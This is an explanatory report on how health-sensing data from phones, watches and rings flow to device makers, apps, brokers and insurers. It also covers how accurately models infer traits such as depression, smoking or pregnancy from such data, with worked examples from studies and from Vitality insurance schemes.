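# Misuse of health-sensing data from phones and wearables by insurers, employers, lenders, advertisers and the state

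## What is behavioural sensing data, and who ends up holding it?

Behavioural sensing data are records of what a person does and how their body responds, such as steps, sleep, heart rate, location, typing and screen use. Phones, watches and rings collect them all day and, for many wearers, all night. AI models use these records to make inferences, which are conclusions about a person that the data do not state, such as probable depression or pregnancy. Doctors and wearers want these inferences for health reasons. Insurers, employers, lenders, advertisers and police may want them for other reasons. Any use of data for a purpose other than the original one is a secondary use. Some secondary uses of health-sensing data have already happened, others are technically possible, and some are only feared. The secondary uses a person faces depend first on who holds the data.

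### What the sensors record

A watch or ring carries few sensors. Jenny Duan, co-founder of the wearable start-up Clair Health, says most devices still use the same sensors as five to ten years ago: an optical heart sensor, a thermometer and perhaps an accelerometer or gyroscope for movement. Her remark appears in *What's your score*, a survey report by the US venture firm and consultancy Rock Health. A phone adds location, a microphone and a log of its own use. The table below combines the sensor list in *Ethical Issues in Democratizing Digital Phenotypes and Machine Learning* (Mulvenna, Bond and colleagues, 2021) with the uses reported in *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 smartphone studies. It also includes the heart sensor found in wearables.

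| Sensor or log | What it records | What it commonly stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | Movement of the device or its wearer | Steps, physical activity, sleep and waking |
| Optical heart sensor | Light reflected from the skin, which varies with each pulse of blood | Heart rate; its variability serves as a proxy for stress or recovery |
| GPS and other location signals | Coordinates over time | Time at home, number of places visited, daily routine |
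| Microphone | Sound level, sometimes speech | Sociability, changes in the voice |
| Keyboard | Number and timing of key presses, potentially the text | Reaction speed |
| Screen | On or off | Disturbed sleep, if the screen lights up between midnight and 6 a.m. |
| App and call logs | Which apps run and for how long; calls made and received | Social contact |

*Privacy in consumer wearable technologies* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a typical smartwatch collects tens of thousands of data points a day from steps and heart rate alone.

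Nearly all of this data is collected passively, in the background, without the person having to do anything once collection is on. In the older method, a patient fills in a depression questionnaire at the clinic or answers short prompts on a phone during the day, which researchers call ecological momentary assessment and value because it does not rely on memory. Someone who answers a question can see what it is about and can skip it or answer less than truthfully, but passive collection doesn't give them that chance. Passive collection still depends on questionnaires, though. Of the 65 studies that Dumas and colleagues reviewed, 41 checked their sensor data against clinical rating scales. A model learns to interpret patterns of movement from people who also filled in a questionnaire, and its owner can then apply it to people who never did.

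*Data mining for health* (Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues, 2018) also distinguishes "content-free" data, such as tapping speed, from "content-rich" data, such as location, searches or social media posts. It warns that even content-free data can be used to infer personal matters.

### Digital phenotyping and its name

Computer scientists began estimating behaviour and mood from phone sensors in the early 2000s, under names such as "reality mining" and "context sensing". Medical researchers took this up later and called it "digital phenotyping", a term that dates from 2015 according to *Digital phenotyping, behavioral sensing, or personal sensing* (Mohr, Shilton and Hotopf, 2020). A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, and digital phenotyping means estimating a person's health or behaviour from data that personal devices produce. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome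 Trust, two large funders of medical research, both adopted the term.

The medical hopes are reasonable. Psychiatrists have relied on what patients report about their mood at occasional appointments, and a phone could track mood in the weeks between. Neurologists test memory and attention in the clinic, at some expense, and a phone could measure them cheaply in daily life. Martinez-Martin and colleagues list early signs of dementia, relapse into depression and the severity of Parkinson's disease among the possible targets. Studies of how well models do these tasks are typically small, with a median of 52 participants and eight weeks in the 2026 review.

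Mohr and colleagues, who work in the field, objected to the name, though medicine has kept it. They argued that it is informative to physicians because it places the method beside genetics and diagnosis, but that to patients it sounds medical and complicated, and fails to convey that "we are engaging in a sensitive form of surveillance" of sleep, movements, contacts and possible mental illness. They preferred "personal sensing" because the people who supply the data most need to understand the risk. They did not test whether patients understand one name better than the other, so their argument is plausible but unproven. As a reason for urgency, they cited an analysis of network traffic from 30 leading apps for mental health and quitting smoking, in which more than 80% of the apps shared data for advertising and marketing and only 28% disclosed this in a privacy policy.

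### One night of sleep, from the finger outwards

The smart ring made by Oura, a Finnish company, is a good example because the company publishes so much about where the ring's data go. Oura also did relatively well when Doherty and colleagues rated the privacy policies of 17 wearable makers on 24 criteria. It received two high-risk marks, while Xiaomi, the worst performer, received 16.

During the night the ring measures heart rate, movement, temperature and breathing, and sends the readings by Bluetooth to an app on the wearer's phone. At this stage only the wearer should be able to see them. But Mozilla Foundation's *Ultrahuman Ring Privacy Review* describes a flaw in a rival ring that lets anyone in range with the Ultrahuman app sync with the ring and read its data once the wearer's own Bluetooth connection drops.

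The app then sends the night's data to the maker's servers. *The Newer, the More Secure*, a study of Bluetooth attacks on fitness trackers, describes this route from tracker to app to company server as the general pattern. Some devices upload automatically. In *Longitudinal Multimodal Sensing of Physical Activity and Well-Being in Older Adults* (2026), the participants' sleep trackers sent their records to the servers of their maker, Withings, when they detected that the sleeper had woken, and the researchers' software collected the records from there once a day.

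Oura keeps both the measurements and what it calculates from them, such as sleep phases, on its servers. In a white paper for business customers, Oura (2026) states that it encrypts data on the way to its cloud and in storage. This guards against thieves, but the company can still read everything. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's own devices can unlock the data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, compared ten makers in *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports* (2026) and found that only Apple uses end-to-end encryption, and only for data in its Health app.

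Several parties can therefore lawfully see the night's data at this stage: authorised Oura staff, contractors that process data for the company, a buyer if the company is sold, and public authorities with a valid legal demand. The *ŌURA Health Privacy Policy* (2026) sets out all of this access and states that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally does not cover Oura's consumer service. The wearer may not know this, since the policies that Doherty and colleagues read averaged 6,113 words. Since June 2026, Oura has promised to notify the wearer of police requests where the law allows. EFF found that only four of the ten makers promise this, and that two, Apple and Google, regularly publish reports on government requests.

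Connected apps may also receive the data if the wearer links Oura to Apple's or Google's health store, a training app or an AI chatbot. Mozilla Foundation's *Oura Ring Privacy Review* confirms that this sharing is off until the wearer turns it on, so the wearer knows about it at the time of linking. Each recipient then follows its own terms. Disconnecting stops new data, but Oura warns that it cannot recall what the other company already has. Each link also adds a place where data can leak, and *WatchWitch* (2025), a study of the Apple Watch, notes that large leaks of data from Apple's health store have already occurred through outside companies.

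Data often pass from the device maker to the connected app through an intermediary. Health API Guy, a newsletter on health software, explains how firms such as Terra, ROOK and Validic do this. The app displays the intermediary's connection window, and the wearer logs in to Oura or Garmin through it. The intermediary then fetches the data, cleans them and delivers them to the app. A wearer could easily mistake that window for part of the app and never learn that a third company handled their sleep data.

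Software development kits are even harder to notice. These are ready-made components from other companies that a developer builds into an app for advertising, usage statistics or location features. *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025) examined 9,976 Android apps containing kits that scan for nearby wireless signals. It found 24 of these kits sharing scan results or location with 21 advertising and tracking kits in the same apps. Android does not isolate the kits in an app from one another, so they can exchange data without restriction. The study documents this sharing only for location and wireless scans, but sleep records could be shared in the same way, since kits in a sleep app are not isolated either.

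Other tests provide similar but inconclusive evidence. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found many third-party trackers in the apps it tested, most of them used to profile users for targeted advertising. According to Digital Trends' *Bremen researchers uncover mobile health apps*, University of Bremen researchers tested 20 popular health apps and found that all 20 sent user data to other countries, many before the user had agreed to anything. Oura says it shares no data from its ring service with advertisers.

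Clinics usually get the data from patients themselves. The Oura app can produce a PDF summary of sleep and movement for a doctor, and 59% of wearable owners in Rock Health's survey had discussed their data with a healthcare provider. Automatic transfer is rarer, partly because providers fear liability if a clinician overlooks a warning. The patient knows the clinic has a copy, and in the United States HIPAA generally protects that copy once it is in the clinic's records. This protection does not extend to the copy on the device maker's servers.

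Insurers and employers can get data directly from a device maker. Oura sells organisations a web platform for viewing members' data, and names health plans and government agencies among its customers. The wearer receives an invitation that sets out which data the organisation wants and for how long. If the wearer consents, the organisation may see their name, date of birth, heart rate, and the length and phases of their sleep. It also becomes legally responsible for its copy, under its own privacy policy. A wearer who withdraws can stop the sharing and delete what is on the platform, but cannot delete data the organisation has already extracted. Healthcare Dive reports that 12% of device owners in the Rock Health survey got theirs from an insurer or employer, while more than half bought their own.

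The last holder is the data broker, a company that buys, combines and sells personal data about people it has no direct dealings with. Oura states that it sold no personal information in the preceding twelve months, but EFF writes that many makers share data for marketing or to influence insurance rates. If a maker refuses to sell, a broker can still buy the data from a connected app or software kit whose terms permit the sale. The wearer would have little chance of finding out about such a sale.

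### Who wears the devices

Rock Health surveyed 8,000 US adults in December 2025. Forty-six per cent owned a smart watch or ring, up from 13% in 2015, though growth has levelled off. Fifty-seven per cent owned either a wearable or another connected device, such as a smart scale or glucose monitor. The survey was online, which may favour people who like gadgets, but *Wearable Health-Tracking Devices and Adherence to Physical Activity Guidelines Among US Adults*, an analysis of 6,686 people from a 2024 national survey, similarly reports that 40.9% used a wearable to track their health. *Current use of specific wearables and factors that would motivate future use* reports that 902 of 2,591 adults in Germany, about 35%, owned one. Far more people have phones, which record location, typing and screen use even when their owners have no wearable.

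People who use wearables tend to have higher incomes and better health than people who don't. In the 2024 US data, 57.0% of users had a household income of $75,000 or more, compared with 36.5% of non-users, and 12.6% rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 20.4%. Users were also more than six years younger on average, which probably explains part of the health gap. This kind of survey can't show that the devices made anyone healthier. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* found that, even among Fitbit owners, people with health insurance wore their devices on more days than people without it. If insurers or employers came to expect such data, people without any would more often be poor or ill.

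### The concern, and three ways to harm

Martinez-Martin and colleagues set out what became the standard version of this concern in 2018. They wrote that digital phenotyping can "transform seemingly mundane data into powerful indicators of mental function", and they expected interest from the military, employers, insurers and the criminal justice system. They also noted that the same record falls under different rules depending on whether a clinic, a university, an employer or an app company holds it. They thought the consumer market was the most pressing case because accountability there was weakest. They did not oppose the technology, and some of them worked at Mindstrong Health, a company developing it. Much of what they described was a forecast. In their insurance example, which did not involve wearables, Facebook had blocked insurers from using its data to identify conscientious drivers.

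The data can harm the person they describe in three ways. One is a leak, where someone with no right to the data gets them through a break-in or a badly secured server. Doherty and colleagues cite an incident that exposed more than 61 million fitness-tracker records. The obvious remedy is better security, and end-to-end encryption offers the most protection because a thief who copies the server can't read the data.

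In lawful sale or sharing, the company itself passes the data on because its terms allow it or a court order requires it. Encrypting stored data does not prevent this, because the company can decrypt it. The user's protection depends on whether the company holds data it can read, and on what the law and the company's own promises allow it to do with that data.

The third way is to pressure the wearer into disclosing the data. An insurer offers a discount for a year of sleep data, or an employer invites staff to join a wellness programme and notices who declines. The wearer may read the whole consent form and still sign it because refusing would mean losing the discount or being noticed by the employer. Secure storage, end-to-end encryption and a ban on selling data do not prevent this, because the wearer can unlock the data and the insurer or employer can ask them for it.

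## What can a model infer about a person, and how reliably?

Published models can infer many things about a person from sensor data, including whether they smoke or have a job. A few of these inferences are very accurate, but those about mental health are typically only moderately better than a guess based on age, sex, weight and race, and they often fail on people unlike those in the original study.

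### From readings to an estimate

*Student Mental Health Screening via Fitbit Data Collected During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lopez, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) used the traditional four-step method. The researchers collected Fitbit data from 166 college students and kept the data from the 88 who supplied at least a week of continuous records.

The first step turns the stream of readings into features, which are numbers that summarise it. The researchers totalled steps and averaged heart rate over blocks of one to 24 hours, then described each week by statistics such as the mean, the range and the entropy, a measure of irregularity. In the second step, they gave each week a label, the answer the model should learn to give. They took it from the depression questionnaire closest in time to that week and counted a score of 10 or more as depression. The third step is training, in which an algorithm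 searches for the combination of features that best reproduces the labels. A decision tree, one of the algorithms they tried, repeatedly splits the weeks on whichever feature best separates the two labels. In the last step, prediction, the trained model estimates the label for a week that has none.

A model trained this way learns to predict questionnaire answers. No clinician examined the students, though Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that a clinical examination would have been better.

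The study's best depression model used sleep data and reached an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines the share of the people the model flags who are ill and the share of ill people it flags. Because 53.7% of the students screened positive for depression, flagging every student would score about 0.70 without any Fitbit data. The best anxiety model scored 0.79, compared with about 0.75 for flagging everyone.

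### What foundation models changed

The need for labels limits this method, because someone has to fill in a questionnaire or give a blood sample for each one. A foundation model is a large model that is first trained on unlabelled data and can then be adapted to many prediction tasks with few labelled examples.

The largest model for wearable data is Google's SensorFM, described in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Google trained it on ten weeks of records from each of five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users, who had agreed to let the company use their de-identified data for research and for developing health products. The paper reports a total of over one trillion minutes. Ten weeks from five million people is only about half a trillion minutes of clock time, so the figure probably counts several sensors running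 at once.

The watch reduces its readings to 34 numbers a minute, including measures of heart rhythm, movement, sleep and skin temperature. The researchers hid parts of each day's data and trained the model to fill them in, which it can only do well by learning how these signals normally go together. The trained model turns a person's record into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. For each new task, the researchers fitted a simple weighted formula to the embeddings of people whose answers they knew.

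They tested 35 tasks on 13,985 people from three US studies. The table shows some of the yes-or-no tasks. Each score is an AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The third column shows the score of a formula that uses only age, sex, body-mass index and race.

| Trait | Source of the label | Demographics only | SensorFM, sensor data only |
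|---|---|---|---|
| Currently working | Self-report | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Smoking | Self-report | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | Self-report | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| On Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes | Self-report | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Disability | Self-report | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Depression score of 10 or more | Questionnaire | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Diagnosis of depression or anxiety | Self-report | 0.63 | 0.72 |
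| Persistent stress | Questionnaire | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Anxiety score of 10 or more | Questionnaire | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Takes diabetes medication | Self-report | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pre-diabetes | Blood test | 0.73 | 0.70 |

SensorFM beat the demographics-only formula on 24 of 30 tasks by the paper's count, although the paper's detailed results list 31 comparisons, with 24 wins and seven losses. Some inferences that seem to come from sensor data can therefore be made from demographics alone. For depression, demographics alone provide about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Three of the seven losses are trivial because they concern heart-risk scores that doctors calculate partly from age and sex.

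The watch data add most on the lifestyle tasks. An employer or lender might not know that someone is on Medicaid or takes an antidepressant. Age, sex, weight and race are weak predictors of both, but the watch data rank people fairly well on each. The smoking score is less certain than it looks because the test included only about 120 smokers.

Leaving age or weight out of the data also does little to stop a model from using them, because it can estimate both from the sensor readings. SensorFM's estimates correlate at 0.92 with people's stated age and at 0.81 with their body-mass index. Adding age, sex, body-mass index and race to the depression model raised its AUC by only 0.004.

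These scores measure how well a model predicts the labels, which can be wrong. Of the 35 tasks, 21 take their labels from self-reports, eight from screening questionnaires and six from laboratory tests. If people conceal their smoking or have an undiagnosed condition, the model is both trained and tested on wrong labels. Narayanswamy and colleagues call for checks against medical records.

For mental health, SensorFM was modestly more accurate than the traditional method. It scored 0.73 on depression, compared with 0.68 for a model using hand-made features from the same watches. The larger change is in the effort needed to add a new task. The researchers had language-model agents write and test the prediction formulas in more than 30,000 experiments, run in an online notebook on ordinary processors. The agents' formulas beat the simple ones on 16 of 20 yes-or-no tasks. An organisation that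 held such embeddings and already recorded outcomes such as sick days or missed payments could technically build its own predictor the same way, but the paper doesn't show anyone doing this.

Taking the watch off now and then offers little protection. The researchers deleted an hour from each day and had the model fill it in. The average daily step count was then 6,208, compared with 5,959 when the gap was left empty and a true average of 6,227. These are averages, so the estimate for one person's missing hour could still be badly wrong. The hand-made features included the share of missing data, so a model that uses them also treats not wearing the device as behaviour.

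Apple researchers Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) used coarser data in *Beyond Sensor Data*. They took hourly averages of 27 measures that an iPhone and Apple Watch already calculate, such as steps, walking speed and resting heart rate, covering 15 million weeks from about 162,000 volunteers. They trained a model to give similar embeddings to weeks from the same person and different embeddings to weeks from different people. They then tested it on 57 tasks, both alone and combined with an earlier Apple model that uses the optical heart sensor's signal directly.

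The model predicted sex best, with an AUC of 0.999, and estimated age to within 3.7 years on average. Both figures may be inflated, because some of the 27 measures come from formulas that already use age and sex. Among the health states that change over time, pregnancy was the easiest to detect. Its AUC was 0.86 from behaviour alone and 0.92 with the heart-sensor model added, probably because pregnancy alters both the body and how a person moves. Injury was the hardest, at 0.68 from behaviour alone and 0.69 combined. Respiratory infection reached 0.76 combined. For diabetes, the heart sensor alone did better than behaviour alone, and combining them added nothing.

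The other 47 tasks concerned medical history and medication. Erturk and colleagues compared the model with a simple formula that used weekly averages, age, sex and body-mass index. The model did better on 39 of the 47 tasks, but the median gain was only 0.017. As with SensorFM, anyone with a basic activity summary and a date of birth could get much of the same information.

### Reading behaviour from encrypted traffic

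Some inferences don't need a wearable or even an app on the phone. Encryption hides the content of messages and web pages, but an internet provider can still see when a phone communicates, how much data it exchanges and, often, the name of the site or service it connects to. *From Packets to Patterns* (Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information reflects how people feel.

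The researchers enrolled 42 students for seven weeks and routed their phone traffic through a server that recorded only this outer information. Twenty-five students supplied enough data to analyse. The researchers sorted the traffic into categories such as communication, social media and streaming, and trained a model to fill in missing hours, much as Google did with watch data. They then compared the patterns the model had learned with weekly questionnaires on sleep, stress and loneliness.

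Fourteen associations passed the study's checks. They involved learned patterns such as late-night social media use, evening streaming and phone silence between 2 and 4 a.m. Simple traffic totals also showed differences between students. Those who streamed more tended to be lonelier, and those with a clear contrast between busy days and quiet nights tended to sleep better. But only the learned patterns tracked changes in the same student from week to week. Those changes were most closely related to loneliness, while the link with stress was mainly a difference between students.

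These associations are weak evidence about individuals. To pass the checks, an association had to reduce the error in predicting a score by just over 0.5% and place more than 60% of the weekly scores on the correct side of the average. Mahmood and colleagues report associations and do not claim to predict anyone's mood, though they cite earlier work that classified people as depressed from similar traffic.

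The study still matters because, as Mahmood and colleagues point out, an internet provider can observe much the same information. The provider also knows its customer's name, which the researchers had replaced with a code. A phone's permission settings don't prevent this, since the phone has to send traffic through the provider to work. A privacy service that reroutes the traffic hides it from the provider but exposes it to the company running the service. Internet providers could therefore make similar inferences in principle, but the study gives no evidence that any of them do.

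### Why mental-health models transfer poorly

Much of the early optimism about mood sensing came from studies of students. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* reproduced the high accuracy that such studies had reported for phone location data, but the same approach did only slightly better than chance on a varied sample from across the United States. It performed poorly in every demographic group.

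Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*. They found that the behaviours that accompany depression differ between demographic and socioeconomic groups. Staying at home on a weekday, for example, might be a sign of withdrawal in an office worker but routine for someone who works nights. The tool also rated people with depression in some groups as being at lower risk than healthier people in other groups. Adler and colleagues suggest building tools for particular populations. This may help, but training separate models for more uniform groups brought little improvement in the location study.

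Models also transfer poorly between datasets. The GLOBEM benchmark tested 18 algorithms on four long-running sensing datasets. According to the summary in *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026), many of the results were near chance when a model trained on one dataset was used to detect depression in another. The datasets came from different years as well as different institutions, according to *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language* (2026). Habits can change quickly. A model that had learned in 2019 to treat long days at home as a sign of depression would have flagged much of a campus in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home.

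Models are more accurate when fitted to the people they describe. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model inferred mood poorly across countries but much better once the researchers adapted it to each country. A company that already holds years of a customer's data and some of their answers therefore has an advantage over one that buys a month of records. Wang and colleagues' own system, which compares cancer survivors with their personal baselines, was still more accurate when it also had a current diary entry. When it estimated whether a person wanted help managing their emotions, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on yes and no cases) was 65% without the entry and 74% with it.

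General-purpose language models can now make some of these predictions without training data, but the predictions are still not reliable. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model two weeks of a student's sensing data, another two weeks from at least 50 days later, and the student's first depression score, then asked it whether the student had improved, stayed the same or got worse. Their main test used the public GLOBEM data. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) describes this dataset as covering 497 University of Washington students in yearly groups from 2018 to 2021.

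Separate agents assessed sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use, each with a summary of published findings, and other agents combined these assessments into a score. The system was right for 56% of 124 students. Always answering "the same" would have been right for 45%, and the best conventionally trained model was right for 47%. Some of the system's accuracy may come from the first score alone, since a student who starts at zero can't improve. For anxiety, the system was right for 45%, compared with 42% for the constant answer. Asking the language model directly, without the agents, was less accurate than the constant answer on both outcomes.

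Larger foundation models might transfer better, and SensorFM was still improving as its developers added data. But they tested it on people from the same studies that supplied the labels. All of these people used a Fitbit or Pixel Watch, and 79% were white. Narayanswamy and colleagues warn that the model may not perform as well on other devices or in the general population.

### Wrong about most people it flags, but still profitable

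A moderately accurate test can be unfair to individuals but still useful to an institution. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have depression, and that a test has 70% sensitivity (the share of people with depression it flags) and 70% specificity (the share of people without depression it does not flag). The test flags 70 of the 100 people with depression and 270 (30%) of the 900 without it.

| | Depression | No depression | Total | Share with depression |
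|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 | 21% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 630 | 660 | 4.5% |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Almost four in five of the people flagged by the test are not depressed, because healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one, and even a modest error rate among the healthy produces more false alarms than there are ill people. The test is right for 700 of the 1,000 people, while labelling everyone healthy would be right for 900.

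If anything, these assumptions overstate how accurate such models are. SensorFM's AUC of 0.73 for depression corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 66% each, if the scores of people with and without depression follow bell curves of equal width.

Research samples can make such a test look better than it would be in ordinary use, because they often contain a larger share of ill people and so fewer healthy people for the test to flag wrongly. In SensorFM's depression test, 29% of participants were above the cut-off. With that share, the same 70% test would be correct for 49% of the people it flagged. Among the students in Lopez and colleagues' study, it would be correct for 73% of those flagged.

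A flagged person is about four and a half times as likely to have depression as an unflagged one (21% versus 4.5%), and this difference is what matters to an institution. If each person with depression cost the institution $1,000 a year more than other people, the extra cost would average $206 per flagged person and $45 per unflagged person. An insurer pricing by group average, or an employer turning away flagged applicants, could gain from this difference without learning which of the 340 flagged people were ill. The 270 people flagged in error would be overcharged or turned away, and the institution would have little financial reason to identify them.

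A clinic can use the same test with much less harm, because a false alarm there leads to a conversation or a proper assessment that can correct it. Narayanswamy and colleagues intend SensorFM's predictions for this kind of screening, not to replace diagnosis. When a false alarm affects a price or leads to a rejection, there is usually no follow-up that could correct it.

An institution gains only if the model works on its own customers or applicants. If the model transferred so badly that it flagged half of the people with depression and half of those without, it would flag 500 people, 450 of whom did not have depression. The share with depression would be 10% among both the people it flagged and those it didn't, so the institution would gain nothing while wrongly flagging more people than before. It could discover this by comparing the outcomes of the two groups, but if it had rejected everyone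 the model flagged, it would have no outcomes for them.

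## How could insurers use it?

Even a weak sign of future illness could be worth money to an insurer. US law bars most health insurers from using such signs to set prices, but generally allows life, disability and long-term care insurers to do so. The best-documented use so far is a discount for life insurance customers who share their activity data. In Britain, premiums rise faster for some customers who share too little data. There appears to be no documented case of an insurer refusing someone cover because of wearable data.

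### What US law lets insurers price

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover a person, on what terms and at what price. The more closely an insurer tailors that decision to each person's risk, the less it pools risk. Risk pooling means charging people of different risk the same or similar premiums, so that people who claim little help pay for those who claim more.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires insurers that sell health plans to individuals and small employers to accept every applicant, and lets them vary the premium only by age, tobacco use, place of residence and whether the plan covers a family. So an insurer that learned of a heart condition from someone's watch could not charge that person more for it. Short-term health plans are exempt from these rules, and employers may tie part of the cost of their plans to wellness programmes.

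Tobacco use is the only health habit on the list, and insurers may charge tobacco users up to 50% more. Google's SensorFM model was fairly good at ranking smokers above non-smokers from watch data, so a health insurer could in principle use such a model to check what applicants say about smoking. No insurer is known to do this.

An insurer that can't charge sick people more can still try to attract healthy ones. Jackson's *Rethinking Risk in a Connected World*, an article in the American Academy of Actuaries' magazine, reports an actuary's account of a health insurer that bought a tennis magazine's mailing list because it expected the readers to make fewer claims. A list of people who log a run three times a week would serve the same purpose.

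Life, disability and long-term care insurers routinely ask applicants about their health, check their medical records and assign them a risk class that determines the premium. State laws forbid unfair discrimination, but charging more to a group that costs more to insure usually counts as fair. Federal law on genetic discrimination does not cover these products. Long-term care insurers would be particularly interested in early signs of dementia, which researchers hope to detect from phones.

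### Where the data could enter

A life insurer could ask an applicant for a year of step counts, much as it now asks for a blood test. This is technically easy and some companies in the industry promote it, but there is little sign that insurers do it. Even the British insurer Vitality, which launched a policy with monthly premiums based on Apple Watch activity, calculated the first premium from ordinary questions about age, medical history and habits, according to Brazier's *Vitality launches new Apple Watch-based life proposition*. Brazier's *Vitality shelves Active Life proposition as standalone product* reports that Vitality withdrew the policy within about five months and folded it into its other life insurance.

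If insurers used wearable data to assess applications, errors in the data could also affect their decisions. Jackson cites a 2022 review suggesting that heart-rate readings may be less reliable on darker skin. An applicant refused because of an inaccurate reading might never find out.

Most current schemes collect data after the policy starts and reward customers for being active. These customers have already passed underwriting, so the data affect the price or the perks, not whether they have cover.

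Third, insurers could use the data to assess claims. A disability insurer could compare a claimant's step count with their account of being unable to work. The behavioural economist Doron Samuell, whom Jackson quotes, argues that behavioural data could help insurers pay likely valid claims faster and examine the others more closely. In Samuell's view, honest customers otherwise subsidise dishonest ones. Samuell also warns against treating a prediction as a verdict on a person. This matters here because steps are a poor measure of fitness for work. Someone with severe depression may still walk for hours, and someone with a bad back may walk a lot on one good day.

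Health-sensing data could also lead an insurer to recheck an old application. John Hancock's *JH Producer Guide* (2024), written for insurance agents, states that the company may check an application after issuing a policy and may cancel the policy if it finds a material misrepresentation. The guide mentions medical records as a source for these checks, but not wearables. Watch data suggesting that a policyholder smokes could prompt such a check, but this remains a concern with no documented example.

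### John Hancock Vitality

John Hancock, a large US life insurer, began offering a reward programme called Vitality in 2015. In John Hancock (2018), the company announced that it was moving entirely from traditional life insurance to policies that include Vitality. A subsidiary of Discovery, a South African insurance group, provides the programme. Customers get a basic version, Vitality GO, which doesn't affect premiums. John Hancock warns that premiums under the fuller version, Vitality PLUS, may vary with how much the customer participates.

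Members earn points for healthy activities and test results, and their points each year determine their status. The table shows the points needed for each status and the share of the premium that John Hancock refunds on one product, Simple Term with Vitality.

| Status | Points needed in a year | Premium refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 0 | 0% |
| Silver | 3,500 | 5% |
| Gold | 7,000 | 10% |
| Platinum | 10,000 | 15% |

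In the company's example, a 30-year-old who pays $2,008 a year and reaches Platinum gets $302 back. John Hancock advertises larger savings on other policies, up to 25% compared with the same policy without PLUS. The amount depends on the customer's age, underwriting result, policy type and status.

Members earned points for sleep as well as exercise, according to John Hancock's *JH Vitality Points Guide* (2023). Those under 70 earned 10 points for a day with 5,000 to 9,999 steps, 20 for 10,000 to 14,999 and 30 for 15,000 or more. Members could also earn up to 900 points a year for good sleep. John Hancock capped points for physical activity at 7,000 a year, so a member could not reach Platinum by walking alone.

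A member earned 1,000 points each for having a body-mass index in the normal range, low blood glucose, low cholesterol and low blood pressure, and for not using tobacco. Taking each of the four tests earned another 125 points, so a non-smoker with good readings had 5,500 points, enough for Silver, without doing any exercise. A smoker who took the same tests and missed every target had 500, and would have had to walk 10,000 steps a day on 250 days of the year to make up the difference. John Hancock therefore rewarded people partly for already being healthy, although some of them may have worked to become so.

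The company also states that 89% of members have saved on premiums. According to notes on the same John Hancock page, this counts anyone who reached Silver at least once while holding the policy. It excludes policies that have ended, whose holders may well be more likely to have given up on the programme.

John Hancock promises never to use information given to Vitality to change the insured person's risk class. This protects customers, because someone with a bad year of data can lose the discount but can't be moved from standard risk to high risk. John Hancock also says it will not use the information as "the sole basis" for refusing to reinstate a lapsed policy, so the information could still be one of several reasons for a refusal. The company made the promise about risk class in answer to a question about policies already issued, so it is less clear what would happen if the same person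 applied for a second policy. John Hancock may also change the rewards during the life of the policy.

### Who has paid more

British Vitality customers can pay more because of their activity data. They can add a feature called Optimiser to a life policy and get an immediate discount of up to 30% on term insurance or 40% on whole-of-life insurance. Vitality then adjusts the premium every year according to the customer's status, which customers raise partly by linking a device that tracks their activity. Vitality's *Optimiser supplement*, part of the policy wording, sets out annual increases of 2.5% for someone who stays at Bronze, 1.5% at Silver and 0.5% at Gold. The premium stays the same at Platinum.

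If the full 30% discount cuts a level premium from £100 to £70 a month and the customer stays at Bronze, the premium passes £100 after 15 increases. Over 25 years the customer would pay about 4% less in total than without Optimiser. With a starting discount of 20%, the same customer would pay about 9% more. An inactive customer can therefore gain or lose, depending on the initial discount and how long they keep the policy.

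The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5162704*, a 2024 decision on a couple's complaint, describes an earlier version of the scheme. The service settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. Vitality combined the couple's tracked steps with yearly health checks to set their premium change, which could range from a 4% increase to a 1% decrease. Without a health check, which by then cost £12.50 each, even Platinum members faced a 1% increase. The couple said that after five years they were paying more than the 2019 price of a more expensive plan they had decided against. The ombudsman replied that the other plan's price would have risen too, and awarded nothing beyond the £150 Vitality had already offered for unclear information. The decision doesn't show how much of the increase came from their steps.

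Customers chose the contracts that allow these rises, which are triggered by missing or low activity rather than by a diagnosis drawn from the data. There appears to be no documented case of an insurer obtaining wearable data without the customer's agreement and raising a premium because of it. Such cases could go unnoticed, however, because a customer might not be told which data affected a price.

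Another customer's case shows that unrecorded activity does not lower the price. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6305023*, decided in 2026, a woman asked for discounts for the years before 2023, when she said she had been active but had not linked her phone to Vitality's app. She had earned 26 points in 2017/18, three the next year and none from 2019 to 2022. After a conversation with Vitality in 2023, she soon reached Gold and then Platinum status. An investigator concluded that she had probably been active all along and had only started recording it in 2023. The ombudsman disagreed and rejected her claim because she might not have taken part even if she had known about the larger discount. He added that stored phone data would not have changed his mind, because the scheme requires customers to sync their activity at the time.

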